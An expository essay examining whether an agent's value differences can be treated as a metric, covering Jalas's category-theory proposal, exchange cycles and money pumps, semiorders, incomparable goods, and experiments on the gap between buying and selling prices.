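# Value differences as distances: the metric axioms, exchange cycles and money pumps

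## The proposal that value differences behave like distances

Economists often want to know how far apart in value an agent takes two goods to be. A value difference is a number that measures this. Suppose an agent puts the difference between a bicycle and a guitar at $40, between the guitar and a camera at $30, and between the bicycle and the camera at $70. These numbers fit together like distances along a road, since going from the bicycle to the camera through the guitar gives $40 + $30 = $70. If the agent had put the last difference at $90, the numbers would not fit, because the route through the guitar would be $20 shorter than the direct one, which is impossible for distances. When can we treat value differences as distances, and what does it tell us about the agent if we can?

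Mathematics has an exact standard for this. A metric on a set is a rule d that gives a number d(x,y) to every pair of members and satisfies four axioms for all x, y and z:

- Identity: d(x,x) = 0. Everything lies at distance zero from itself.
- Positivity: if x and y are distinct, d(x,y) > 0.
- Symmetry: d(x,y) = d(y,x). The way back is as long as the way there.
- The triangle inequality: d(x,y) ≤ d(x,z) + d(z,y). A detour through z never shortens the trip.

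A set together with a metric is a metric space. Maurice Fréchet studied such spaces in 1906, and Felix Hausdorff named them in 1914. The axioms do not refer to physical space, and many metrics have nothing to do with it. For example, the Hamming distance between two strings of letters of the same length is the number of places at which they differ, and it satisfies all four axioms. Some metrics measure how much change is needed to turn one thing into another, which is fairly close to the idea of exchange.

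### Jalas's framework

In March 2025, Jalas proposed in *Discussion about the assumptions of Category Theory approach to agent-based modeling* that the values agents assign to goods have a metric too. The paper is about agent-based modeling, in which economists simulate a market by giving rules to individual buyers and sellers and observing the combined result of their trades. It uses category theory, the branch of mathematics that describes a subject through objects and the arrows (called morphisms) between them.

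In this framework a good is a set of properties, such as a bicycle's frame, weight, color and brand. An agent's valuations of goods are points in a metric space, and the distance between two points is the value difference between the goods. Jalas collects these spaces into a category called Val, which sits inside the category of all metric spaces. A second category, Ag, holds the attributes of agents. A functor, a map between categories that preserves the way arrows chain together, links the two, so that a change in an agent's attributes (a rise in income, say) corresponds to a change in the agent's valuations. Jalas sketches similar treatments of ownership changes, transactions and price formation, but only as illustrations, and does not develop them rigorously or test them in practice.

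Each axiom becomes a claim about value when d stands for value difference. Identity means that a good does not differ in value from itself, which is hard to dispute. Positivity is a much stronger claim, because it requires any two distinct goods to differ in value, however alike they are. Symmetry means that the difference in value between a guitar and a bicycle is the same in either direction. The triangle inequality means that the value difference between two goods cannot exceed the sum of their differences from a third. Jalas supports it by arguing that if it failed, an agent could create additional value difference between two products just by exchanging them with third products. Jalas would apply the same condition to machine learning, so that an algorithm trained on consumer behavior does not produce imaginary consumers who can do this. A second, separate postulate is that valuations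 are usually non-linear.

Jalas claims that a *realistic* model of an economy may reasonably assume a metric. This claim is about how agents value things, not about whether an agent whose valuations broke an axiom would be irrational. If shoppers regularly put $90 on the direct comparison and $70 on the detour, a model with a metric describes them badly, whether or not they are rational. An argument that such shoppers would lose money may show that they ought to change their valuations, but it cannot show that they have done so. Jalas ends by asking where the two postulates stop being valid and hopes that others will justify or criticize them further.

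### Preferences, exchange cycles and money pumps

A value difference is how much two options differ in value. Most of the theory of choice starts from comparisons that don't include this amount. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the basic relation is weak preference, which holds when an agent finds x at least as good as y. If the agent finds tea at least as good as coffee but does not find coffee at least as good as tea, the agent strictly prefers tea. If the agent finds each at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent. From here on, "prefers" without a qualifier means strict preference.

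Transitivity requires that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Acyclicity is a weaker condition, which requires only that strict preferences never form a cycle. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea violates both conditions. An agent who prefers apples to pears and pears to plums, but is indifferent between apples and plums, violates only transitivity.

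Preferences can form a circle of this kind even when each one seems sensible on its own. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) gives the example of a Mr. S., who is choosing among three university posts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the first to the second because the higher rank is worth more to him than $500, and he prefers the second to the third for the same reason. But he prefers the third to the first, because the salary gap is then $1,000 and matters more to him than the difference in rank. Whichever post he considers, he prefers one of the others.

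An exchange cycle is a series of swaps that ends with the good the agent started with. Swapping a guitar for a camera, the camera for a bicycle and the bicycle for a guitar just like the first is an exchange cycle, and it may be harmless. A cycle becomes a money pump when the agent ends up with less money and a good it could have kept for free. In the standard illustration, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays 10 cents to exchange it for C, 10 more to exchange C for B, and 10 more to exchange B for A. She now has her old stamp back and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses arguments of this type to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Whether they succeed is a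 separate question.

### Three meanings of "value difference"

"Value difference" can mean any of three quantities, and an argument that is sound for one may fail for another.

The first is an unsigned distance, d(x,y), which measures the size of the gap between two goods but not which one the agent prefers. The second is a signed value difference, which is positive if y is worth more to the agent than x and negative if it is worth less. If the agent has a value function v, which assigns each good a single number, then the signed difference from x to y is v(y) − v(x), and the distance is its absolute value, |v(y) − v(x)|. The third is an exchange term, w(x→y), which is the most the agent would pay to swap x for y. It is negative if someone would have to pay the agent to make the swap.

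Suppose the agent in the opening example values the bicycle at $200, the guitar at $160 and the camera at $130, but is somewhat reluctant to trade. The agent would pay only $60 to trade the camera for the bicycle and would want $85 to trade back.

| Quantity | Camera to bicycle | Bicycle to camera |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned distance, d | 70 | 70 |
| Signed value difference | +70 | −70 |
| Exchange term, w | +60 | −85 |

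Only the first row could be a metric as it stands, since a metric is never negative and has the same value in both directions. The signed differences change sign when the direction is reversed. The exchange terms do too, but here they also change size, which can't happen in the other two rows. Dropping the signs makes the exchange terms candidates for a distance, but one must then decide how to treat an agent whose terms are $60 in one direction and $85 in the other.

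All three quantities appear within a few pages of *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences* (Suppes and Winet, 1955). Its formal theory uses unsigned differences. One axiom makes the gap from x to y equal to the gap from y to x, and the main theorem represents gaps as |φ(x) − φ(y)|, where φ is a value function. To explain how someone might observe such gaps, Suppes and Winet use exchange. An agent's difference between x and y is at least as great as that between u and v if the agent would pay at least as much to replace y with x as to replace v with u. They then propose an experiment that requires signed differences. A housewife who owns none of six household appliances receives two of them, a toaster and a waxer, and must either trade the toaster for a waffle iron or trade the waxer for a blender. She will presumably make the trade that gains her more or,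 if both would leave her worse off, the one that loses her less. Her choice therefore depends on the direction of each difference as well as its size, and Suppes and Winet mention taking account of "the algebraic sign" in a parenthesis.

These moves are valid for an agent with a well-behaved value function, because each quantity, together with which good the agent prefers, then determines the others. Without such a function, one quantity may not determine the others, so evidence about payments may not be evidence about distances.

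A payment may also reflect how well the buyer understands the choice. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) measures preference intensity by the compensation a person would accept to switch from the option they chose to the one they passed over. In the model, this compensation equals the expected gap in utility between the two options, which is twice what the person gains over choosing at random. (With utilities of 10 and 6, the gap is 4. Choosing at random yields 8 on average, so choosing the better option gains 2.) The expected gap depends on what the person has understood, so in this setting a strong preference is a sign that they understand the problem well. A small payment could therefore mean that two goods are close in value, or that the buyer cannot tell which is better.

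### Why a ranking is not enough

Comparing the sizes of differences requires more than an order of preference. Suppose an observer knows only that an agent prefers the bicycle to the guitar and the guitar to the camera. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and 10, 2 and 1 represent it equally well. The two gaps are equal in the first set, but in the second the gap between the bicycle and the guitar is eight times the gap between the guitar and the camera. A scale is ordinal if any change to its numbers that preserves their order is as good as the original. Davidson and colleagues give the Beaufort scale of wind strength as an example.

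An interval scale also preserves comparisons of differences, although its zero and unit are arbitrary. For example, the step from 27°C to 29°C equals the step from 41°C to 43°C, and the two steps remain equal in Fahrenheit. Value differences require at least an interval scale. If someone doubles every number in an agent's value function and adds 50, all the distances double, so the larger of any two distances remains larger.

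Someone who can rank the possible outcomes may still need to know how much more they value one than another in order to choose. Davidson and colleagues illustrated this with a congressman, Wright, who has introduced a bill giving federal aid to schools that do not practice racial discrimination. The bill has one chance in three of passing with the anti-discrimination clause and is practically certain to pass without it. Wright would most like the full bill to pass, then the weakened bill, then no bill, but this ranking does not tell him whether to keep the clause. That depends on the ratio of two value differences, the gap between the full and weakened bills and the gap between the weakened bill and no bill. If the two gaps are equal, he can score the outcomes 2, 1 and 0. Pressing for the full bill is then worth ⅓ × 2 = ⅔ and the weakened bill is worth 1, so he should drop the clause. If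 the first gap is more than twice the second, he should keep it.

Economists were slow to accept comparisons of this kind. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) recounts that Vilfredo Pareto remarked in 1909 that a consumer can know whether passing from one basket of goods to another brings more satisfaction than passing from a third to a fourth, but set the thought aside as too imprecise for science. Oskar Lange took it up in 1934 and claimed that such comparisons yield a value function with meaningful differences. His proof was faulty, and the mathematician Franz Alt supplied a sound one in 1936 by starting from an ordering of *pairs* of options. Meanwhile, the economist R. G. D. Allen had raised a lasting objection that no act of choice reveals whether one preference is stronger than another, so the assumption "can only be supported by introspection." The appliance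 experiment is in effect a reply to Allen, since each trade the housewife makes is both a choice and a comparison of two differences. Baccelli and Mongin cautiously side with Suppes on this. Later theory followed Alt's approach. *Multiutility representations for incomplete difference preorders* (Pivato, 2012) starts from an ordering of changes from one state to another, which contains both the ranking of the states and the strength of the preferences among them.

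Suppes and Winet proved that if an agent's ranking of goods and ranking of differences satisfy eleven axioms, then some value function represents both, and it is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The axioms are demanding. One requires that between any two goods there be a third exactly halfway in value, so no set of six appliances can satisfy them all, as Suppes and Winet noted. A larger finite set can only come closer to satisfying them. Another axiom is transitivity, which is therefore assumed rather than derived.

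When value differences are measured in money, a failure of the triangle inequality may come from how the agent's payments track value rather than from the values themselves. Suppes and Winet required only that larger value differences go with larger payments, and they expressly did not require the two to be proportional. That is enough to rank differences but not to test the triangle inequality, which adds them. Suppose an agent values the camera at 0, the guitar at 1 and the bicycle at 2, and the payments in dollars are the squares of the differences. The agent then pays $1 to go from the camera to the guitar, $1 to go from the guitar to the bicycle, and $4 to go from the camera to the bicycle directly. The payments are in the same order as the differences, but 4 is more than 1 + 1, so the payments break the triangle inequality even though the values lie on a line.

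### A circle that satisfies every axiom

If an agent has a value function v, the distances |v(x) − v(y)| satisfy the triangle inequality because they are distances between points on a line. Positivity can fail, because two distinct goods may have the same value. But an agent whose value differences form a metric need not have orderly preferences, as a small example shows.

The metric axioms do not imply that preferences are transitive, or even acyclic. Suppose an agent prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, and let the value difference be 1 between any two distinct goods and 0 between a good and itself. These distances satisfy all four axioms. Identity holds by definition, positivity holds because 1 is greater than 0, and symmetry holds because the distance is the same in either direction. The triangle inequality requires 1 ≤ 1 + 1 for three distinct goods, and it reduces to 1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ 2 or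 0 ≤ 0 when some of them coincide. This is the discrete metric, which on three points can be drawn as an equilateral triangle.

The reason is that distance is symmetric, so it doesn't show which of two goods the agent prefers. If the agent reversed one preference and came to prefer x to z, its preferences would be transitive, but every distance would still be 1. No further condition on d alone could rule out cycles, because any table of distances between distinct goods is compatible with every combination of preference directions among them.

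A value function that agrees with the preferences does exclude the circle. The signed differences from x to y to z and back to x are v(y) − v(x), v(z) − v(y) and v(x) − v(z), which sum to zero whatever the values are. In a circle of strict preferences, each step leads to a good the agent likes less, so all three differences would have to be negative and could not sum to zero. A lemma in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) shows more generally that a function can give the higher number to the preferred option in every strict preference only if there are no such circles. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) uses a family of functions to represent preferences that no single function can capture. This is promising where an agent cannot compare two goods, but it cannot represent the circle, because no function in the family could respect all three preferences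 at once.

The stamp collector is an agent of this sort. Suppose she would also have to be paid 10 cents to reverse any of her swaps. Any two of her three stamps are then 10 cents apart in both directions, so her value differences satisfy all the metric axioms. She still leaves the shop with the stamp she brought in and 30 cents less.

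## Identity and positivity: equal value, small differences and incomparable goods

The stamp collector has a definite preference between any two of her stamps, so none of the value differences between them is zero. Agents in real markets also meet goods they value equally, goods they can barely tell apart and goods they cannot rank. Such goods make positivity, which requires distinct goods to differ in value, much harder to satisfy than identity.

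In Jalas's framework a good is just a set of properties, so no agent can distinguish two goods with the same properties. Two new guitars of the same model and color are therefore at distance zero. Someone might object that she would never swap her father's guitar for another of the same model and color. Jalas can answer that a guitar's history is one of its properties, so the two were never the same good. But this answer works against every objection, and we learn nothing about an agent from an axiom that no observation could contradict. Some rule has to limit which properties count. Gustafsson faces the same problem with the outcomes of choices, and treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. Under that rule the father's guitar is a separate good, since it is reasonable to care about its history, but a different serial number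 presumably does not make a separate good.

### Taking one of two equal goods

Jalas defends positivity by suggesting that two nonidentical goods always differ in perceived value by "at least an infinitesimal difference." A shopper may find two goods almost exactly equal and still have to choose just one, perhaps because she cannot afford both. Jalas presumably thinks that some difference in value must lead her to choose the one she does.

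But other things can decide which option she takes. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that people choose when differences in their preferences determine what they take, and pick when they are indifferent and take something anyway, as often happens in a grocery store. According to *The Concept of Picking*, an agent whose reasons do not single out one option falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. The shopper might take whatever is nearest.

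Jalas's own axioms support this objection. Suppose a shopper who wants one tin of soup takes one of two identical tins. By the identity axiom, the difference in value between them is zero. If the choice revealed a difference in value, the axiom would be false. Jalas could reply that a tin's place on the shelf is one of its properties, but then no two tins would be identical.

Even when the shopper prefers the good she takes, her choice shows which good she values more but not by how much. Small payments are more informative. Gustafsson assumes that a rational agent who prefers one option to another would give up at least some small amount to get it. If adding one cent to either good would make the shopper choose it, the two goods differ in value by at most about a cent and may well be equal.

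Experimenters can also avoid forcing a choice. Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, gave subjects 50 decisions and let them select several items from a menu. Their revealed preferences typically included many indifferences. Indifference was also widespread in the experiment in *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, where subjects chose among four paid tasks. These results suggest that ties are fairly ordinary, though the subjects may have had tiny preferences that they did not bother to express.

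The word "infinitesimal" also raises a mathematical problem. An infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and every other fraction of that form. Jalas requires d to be a real number, and no real number fits that definition, so a value difference must be either zero or some definite amount. Other number systems contain infinitesimals, but distances drawn from them would not form a metric space in the ordinary sense, which the framework needs. If "infinitesimal" only means "very small," then positivity is just a factual claim that exact ties never occur.

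This claim is hard to combine with measuring value in money. In the earlier example, the agent values the guitar at $160 and the camera at $130. If an extra dollar is always worth a dollar to this agent, the camera plus $30 is worth exactly as much as the guitar, though the two options are distinct. Saying that the values differ by $30 means that adding $30 to the camera would make them equal. Measuring value differences this way therefore requires distinct goods of equal value, which positivity forbids.

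### Grouping goods of equal value

The standard fix is to drop positivity for goods and keep identity, symmetry and the triangle inequality. The result is a pseudometric, in which distinct items can be at distance zero. The distances given by a value function always form a pseudometric.

We can then recover positivity by grouping the goods, with x and y in the same class whenever d(x,y) = 0. Every good belongs with itself by identity, and if x belongs with y, then y belongs with x by symmetry. If x belongs with y and y belongs with z, the triangle inequality gives d(x,z) ≤ 0 + 0 = 0, so x belongs with z. Each good therefore falls into exactly one class.

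The distance between two classes is the distance between any member of one and any member of the other. The choice of members doesn't matter, because if x′ is in the same class as x, then d(x′,y) ≤ d(x′,x) + d(x,y) = d(x,y). Swapping x and x′ gives the opposite inequality, so the two distances are equal, and the same argument works for y. Two different classes are a positive distance apart, since otherwise they would be one class. All four metric axioms therefore hold on the classes.

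In the example, the guitar and the camera with $30 fall into one class. The repair requires little change to Jalas's framework, because the points of its metric space are already valuations rather than goods, and two goods can share a valuation. But a valuation in this framework lists a separate value for each property. Suppose an agent scores one apartment 7 for location and 3 for size, scores another 4 and 6, and adds up the scores. Both apartments total 10, but the distance between their lists can still be positive because the lists differ. That distance measures how different the apartments seem to the agent, rather than how far apart they are in value.

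### Differences too small to notice

Grouping relies on the triangle inequality to ensure that if x and y have equal value, and y and z do too, then so do x and z. Indifference is not always transitive in this way. Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) developed a theory of preference in which it need not be. His example, quoted in Suzuki's *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (2010), concerns someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. If 401 cups range from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, the drinker will be indifferent between any two neighboring cups, but not between the first and the last.

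Gustafsson uses only three cups, with one, two and three lumps of sugar. The drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three.

Luce's model gives each option a value u and adds a threshold δ, the just noticeable difference. The agent prefers x to y only if u(x) > u(y) + δ. Suppose the three cups have values 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and the threshold is 1. The drinker does not notice either step of 0.6 but does notice the full gap of 1.2. Preferences with this structure form a semiorder. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved that, for a finite set of options, preferences fit the model exactly when they satisfy three conditions:

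- No option is preferred to itself.
- If w is preferred to x, and y to z, then w is preferred to z or y is preferred to x.
- If w is preferred to x, and x to y, then any fourth option z is either worse than w or better than y.

*Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) notes that Norbert Wiener had studied such preferences in 1915 and W. E. Armstrong in 1939. The paper also covers interval orders, in which the threshold may vary from one option to another.

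If we count unnoticeable differences as zero, the distances between the cups of coffee violate the triangle inequality: d(1,2) = 0 and d(2,3) = 0, but d(1,3) = 1.2 > 0 + 0. We also can't sort the cups into classes by grouping those at distance zero, because the two-lump cup would belong with both of the others, which don't belong with each other. In Luce's row of 401 cups, grouping neighbors would put every cup in a single class.

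Requiring the drinker to always have some preference does not solve the problem. Gustafsson's drinker prefers less sugar whenever the taste seems the same, to keep her intake down. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, which is a circle. Breaking the ties in favor of more sugar would avoid the circle, but positivity allows her to break them either way.

With several attributes, thresholds can produce a circle without any tie-breaking. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) includes a result by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng that a threshold on one attribute makes only indifference intransitive, while thresholds on several can make strict preference circular. The professor choosing among three posts could be an example. Suppose each step in rank is worth 1 to him and each $500 is worth 1.5, but he ignores a salary gap of $500. If he counted every gap,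 the full, associate and assistant professorships would be worth 2, 2.5 and 3, so the assistant post is best. But when he compares neighboring posts he looks only at rank, so he prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. When he compares full with assistant, he notices the $1,000 gap and prefers assistant, by 3 to 2.

A defender of the metric can reply that a difference can exist without being noticed. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* (Halpern 2018) makes this precise with a robot that tastes coffee. Its sensor measures sugar in steps of ten grains, so 0–9 grains should read 0, 10–19 should read 1, and so on. The sensor is slightly unreliable, so two cups with the same amount of sugar may give readings one apart. The robot therefore reports a difference only when two readings are at least two apart. It always reports cups one grain apart as equally sweet, and if the error is under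 four grains, it never reports cups thirty grains apart as equally sweet. Its reports of equal sweetness are therefore intransitive, although the readings behind them are ordinary numbers. The coffee drinker may be similar. Her underlying distances are 0.6, 0.6 and 1.2, which satisfy the triangle inequality exactly.

Gustafsson points out that the drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly by comparing each with three, because the one-lump cup tastes different from the three-lump cup but the two-lump cup does not. According to *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, positive thresholds make an agent's utility function almost unique, because the just noticeable difference can serve as a unit of measurement. Limited discrimination can therefore provide information about the sizes of utility differences that a perfect ranking would not.

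I find the reply more convincing for sugar than for value.

If the drinker cares only about sweetness she can notice, it is unclear why two lumps would be worth 0.6 more to her than one, even though the extra sugar is in the cup. Jalas also writes of *perceived* value differences, which are the ones that thresholds affect. The triangle inequality holds here only if d measures underlying value and an agent's report of "no difference" does not count as a measurement of zero.

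### Goods that an agent cannot rank

When two goods have equal value, adding one cent to one of them can settle the choice, but for some pairs even a noticeable improvement to one does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses an example from Joseph Raz, in which a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. A slightly improved legal career, say with a higher salary, is better than the original legal career but still does not seem better than the musical one.

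This is the basis of the small-improvement argument. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than the legal career would also be better than the musical career. The improved legal career is not, so the original careers are not equally good. Since neither is better than the other, none of the three usual relations holds between them. The argument applies to preferences as well as to value. Gustafsson calls the result a preferential gap, and separates it from indifference by this same resistance to small changes. (He also argues that such gaps expose an agent to a kind of money pump.)

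Assigning each career a single number can't represent these preferences. If neither the legal nor the musical career has the higher number, their numbers must be equal, so the improved legal career has a higher number than the musical one. Unsigned distances are more flexible, since we could put the two legal careers 1 apart and each of them 5 from the musical career and still satisfy all four metric axioms. But the agent's preferences don't determine the 5, and giving it a sign would make one career better than the other.

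Luce's threshold does not help either. Suppose the musical career also has a slightly improved version, and each improved career is preferred to its original. The second semiorder condition then requires at least one improved career to be preferred to the other original. If neither is, the preferences are not a semiorder, and the careers being too close in value to tell apart cannot fully explain the difficulty.

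Not everyone accepts that the careers are incomparable. Some philosophers think that either one career is better or the two are equal, but we don't know which. Others, including John Broome, think "better" is vague, so it can be indeterminate which of two careers is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether someone is bald. Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, and holds that such pairs can be comparable even if neither is better and the two aren't equal. They are "on a par," a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, running from Michelangelo to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and Chang thinks one small step in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. She concludes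 that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Critics dispute the principle about small steps. The disagreement has limited bearing on measuring an agent's value differences, because on any of these views the agent may have no single number to report.

Many people seem to be in this position. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with alternatives that differed in income, health and social relations, and allowed them to answer "Don't know." About 26% reported being unable to rank some of the alternatives. These answers were associated with longer response times, which suggests difficulty rather than carelessness, although Burone and Decancq do not claim to know the cause of the difficulty. In Gerasimou's experiment, models of incomplete preference best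 explained 22% of subjects, compared with 33% for ordinary utility maximization.

### Intervals and sets of value functions

One alternative is to give each good a range of values. Burone and Decancq do this for whole lives by asking what income, combined with perfect health and social relations, would be neither better nor worse than the person's actual life. Someone with complete preferences has one such income, and someone with incomplete preferences has an interval of them. The choice of which number in the interval to use affects who ranks as worst off. Of the people in the bottom tenth by the lower ends of their intervals, only 42% were still there by the upper ends.

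Intervals also need a rule for comparison. Suppose an agent prefers one good to another only when its whole interval lies higher. This rule cannot represent the two careers and their improvements. The improved legal career must start above the top of the original legal career, and the improved musical career must start above the top of the original musical career. Since the improved legal career is not better than the original musical one, it must start no higher than the latter's top. Put together:

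top of legal < bottom of improved legal ≤ top of musical < bottom of improved musical

So the improved musical career is better than the original legal career, which contradicts the example. In *Value Relations*, Rabinowicz also rejects intervals of permissible preference strength as a model of value. *Parity, interval value, and choice* proves that an interval representation is incompatible with parity.

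A weaker rule ranks one good above another when both ends of its interval are higher. If the legal career runs from 10 to 20, the musical career runs from 5 to 30, and each improvement adds 1 to both ends, then each improved career ranks above its original but not above the other original, as required. But this rule uses two value functions, one for the lower ends and one for the upper ends, and there is no reason to use only two.

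With a set of value functions, x is at least as good as y if and only if every function in the set gives x at least as high a value. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) calls this a multi-representation. In *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026), the functions are ones the agent regards as plausible candidates for their own preferences. Rabinowicz's approach instead uses the preferences that rationality permits, so that two goods are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one. Two functions are enough for the careers:

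| Career | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 10 | 10 |
| Improved legal | 11 | 11 |
| Musical | 8 | 14 |

Both functions rank the improved legal career above the original, but they differ on how either compares with the musical career. The signed value difference from the legal to the musical career is −2 on the first function and +4 on the second, so the agent has a set of differences, whereas a single value function would give only one.

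If the functions share a unit, such as dollars, we can still define a distance as the largest gap that any of them gives. The legal and musical careers are then 4 apart, the improved legal and musical careers 3 apart, and the two legal careers 1 apart. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality. For any third good z, the function with the largest gap between x and y has gaps from x to z and from z to y that add up to at least that much, and the largest gaps for those two pairs are at least as big. The distance is zero only when every function values the two goods equally, so it distinguishes incomparable goods from equal ones. The smallest gap can violate the triangle inequality, as in the example of the three cups of coffee. If one function values three goods at 0, 0 and 10 and another values them at 0, 10 and 10, the smallest gap is 0 between the first and second goods, 0 between the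 second and third, and 10 between the first and third.

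## Symmetry: the gap between buying and selling prices

Distances that come from a value function are always symmetric, but payments may not be. The agent who would pay up to $60 to trade a camera for a bicycle, for example, would want at least $85 to trade back. Payments can measure distance only if the most the agent would pay to trade up equals the least it would accept to trade back down.

Economists have mostly tested symmetry with single goods. Willingness to pay is the most an agent would give to get a good, and willingness to accept is the least it would take to part with it. For a mug, willingness to pay is w(no mug→mug) and willingness to accept is −w(mug→no mug). Symmetry requires the two to be equal. Standard consumer theory predicts that they will be very close for cheap goods. Owning a mug makes someone richer, which could affect how much money the mug is worth to them, but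 a $6 mug hardly changes anyone's wealth.

Jalas's account of prices depends on this prediction. Jalas suggests treating ownership as one of a good's properties, so that a sale changes the good's value for both buyer and seller. If the two agree on the size of the change, that number is the price. An agent would then have one such number for a given mug, whether buying or selling it.

### The mug experiments

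Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, tested the prediction on 44 Cornell students. They first ran three markets in tokens, which each student could redeem for a different sum. Then they gave a coffee mug, priced at $6 in the campus bookstore, to the students in alternate seats. Owners marked the prices at which they would sell, and the others marked the prices at which they would buy. Since ownership had nothing to do with who liked mugs, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands in each market. In four markets, students made 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered $2.75 in the first market and $2.25 in the rest. In the token markets, median buying and selling prices were identical and students traded about as often as predicted, so they evidently understood the forms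 and were not reluctant to trade in general.

People might still misstate their prices out of bargaining habit. In another experiment, Kahneman and colleagues told 59 students that the price would be random, so their answers could not influence it. The median price was $5.75 for sellers and $2.25 for buyers.

A further experiment added a group of "choosers," who owned no mug and chose between a mug and cash at each price. Choosers and sellers both left with either a mug or cash, so a difference in wealth cannot explain a difference in their answers. The median values were $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. Most of the gap therefore came from reluctance to give up the mug, and very little from reluctance to spend money.

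The effect also appears when no money changes hands. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment by Knetsch in which one class received mugs and could swap them for chocolate bars, a second class received chocolate and could swap it for mugs, and a third chose between the two. In the first class 89% ended up with a mug, compared with 10% in the second and 56% in the third. If the classes were alike, at least 79% of students would have kept whichever item they received. Such a student is either indifferent between the items or would have to be paid to swap in either direction. A signed value difference can't represent the second case, because it changes sign when the swap is reversed.

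### Does the gap come from confusion?

Some economists suspected that these prices partly reflect misunderstanding. In a common procedure, subjects state a price and the experimenter then draws an offer at random. A buyer buys if the offer is no higher than the stated price, and a seller sells if it is no lower. Subjects do best by stating their true value, but those used to haggling may not see this. In 2005, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler trained subjects extensively in the procedure before asking about mugs, and found no significant gap. They concluded in *The Willingness to Pay* (2011) that such controls can make the gap for ordinary goods appear or disappear.

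Others then repeated the experiment. A reassessment, *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*, again found no gap for mugs but a persistent one for lotteries. The original study had produced the same lottery result, but the 2005 paper left it out. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, did find a gap for mugs, and later for USB sticks. They report that the gap appeared even among subjects who never chose a plainly inferior option in the paid practice rounds.

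Confusion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the gap remained among the subjects who showed the least confusion. But similar procedures produced a gap for mugs in one study and none in two others. The size of the gap seems to depend on experimental details that nobody has fully identified.

### Buying and selling prices from the same person

In most of these experiments one group buys and another sells, so we never learn both prices for the same person. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2017), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated*, asked a representative sample of 3,000 US adults to price two lottery tickets, both as sellers and as buyers. One ticket had an even chance of paying 10,000 points (about $10) or nothing. To set a selling price, people went down a list of rising sums and marked where they would trade the ticket for the points. To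 set a buying price, they started with 10,000 points and marked how many they would give up for the ticket.

On average, people wanted 90% of a ticket's expected value to sell it but would pay only 66% to buy it. More surprisingly, the two prices were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.1. Noise does not explain this well, because people's selling prices for two different tickets had a correlation of about 0.7, as did their buying prices. In earlier laboratory data, mostly from students, the correlation between buying and selling prices averaged only 0.15 to 0.2. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, added another survey, bringing the total to 4,000 adults, and again found at best a weak relationship. Physical goods may be different. Someone allergic to a food, for instance, would presumably put a low price on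 it both as a buyer and as a seller.

An economist might recover a symmetric value difference by averaging the buying and selling prices. Suppose each person has a true value v for a ticket and a personal markup k, and sells at v × k but buys at v ÷ k. The product of the two prices is v², so its square root is the true value. The correlation between the two prices could still be near zero if markups varied as much between people as values did. The economist would then need both prices, because buying prices alone would give almost no information about selling prices.

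### Why sellers ask for more

Kahneman and colleagues attribute the gap to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Suppose a mug is worth $4.50 to a chooser, and losses count 1.5 times as much as gains. A seller loses the mug and so wants $4.50 × 1.5 = $6.75. A buyer loses money and so will pay $4.50 ÷ 1.5 = $3. A single weight does not fit the results of the mug experiment, because the sellers' median was 2.3 times the choosers' but the choosers' was only 1.1 times the buyers'. Loss aversion can still explain these results if the weight is larger for mugs than for money, perhaps because people do not feel ordinary spending as a loss.

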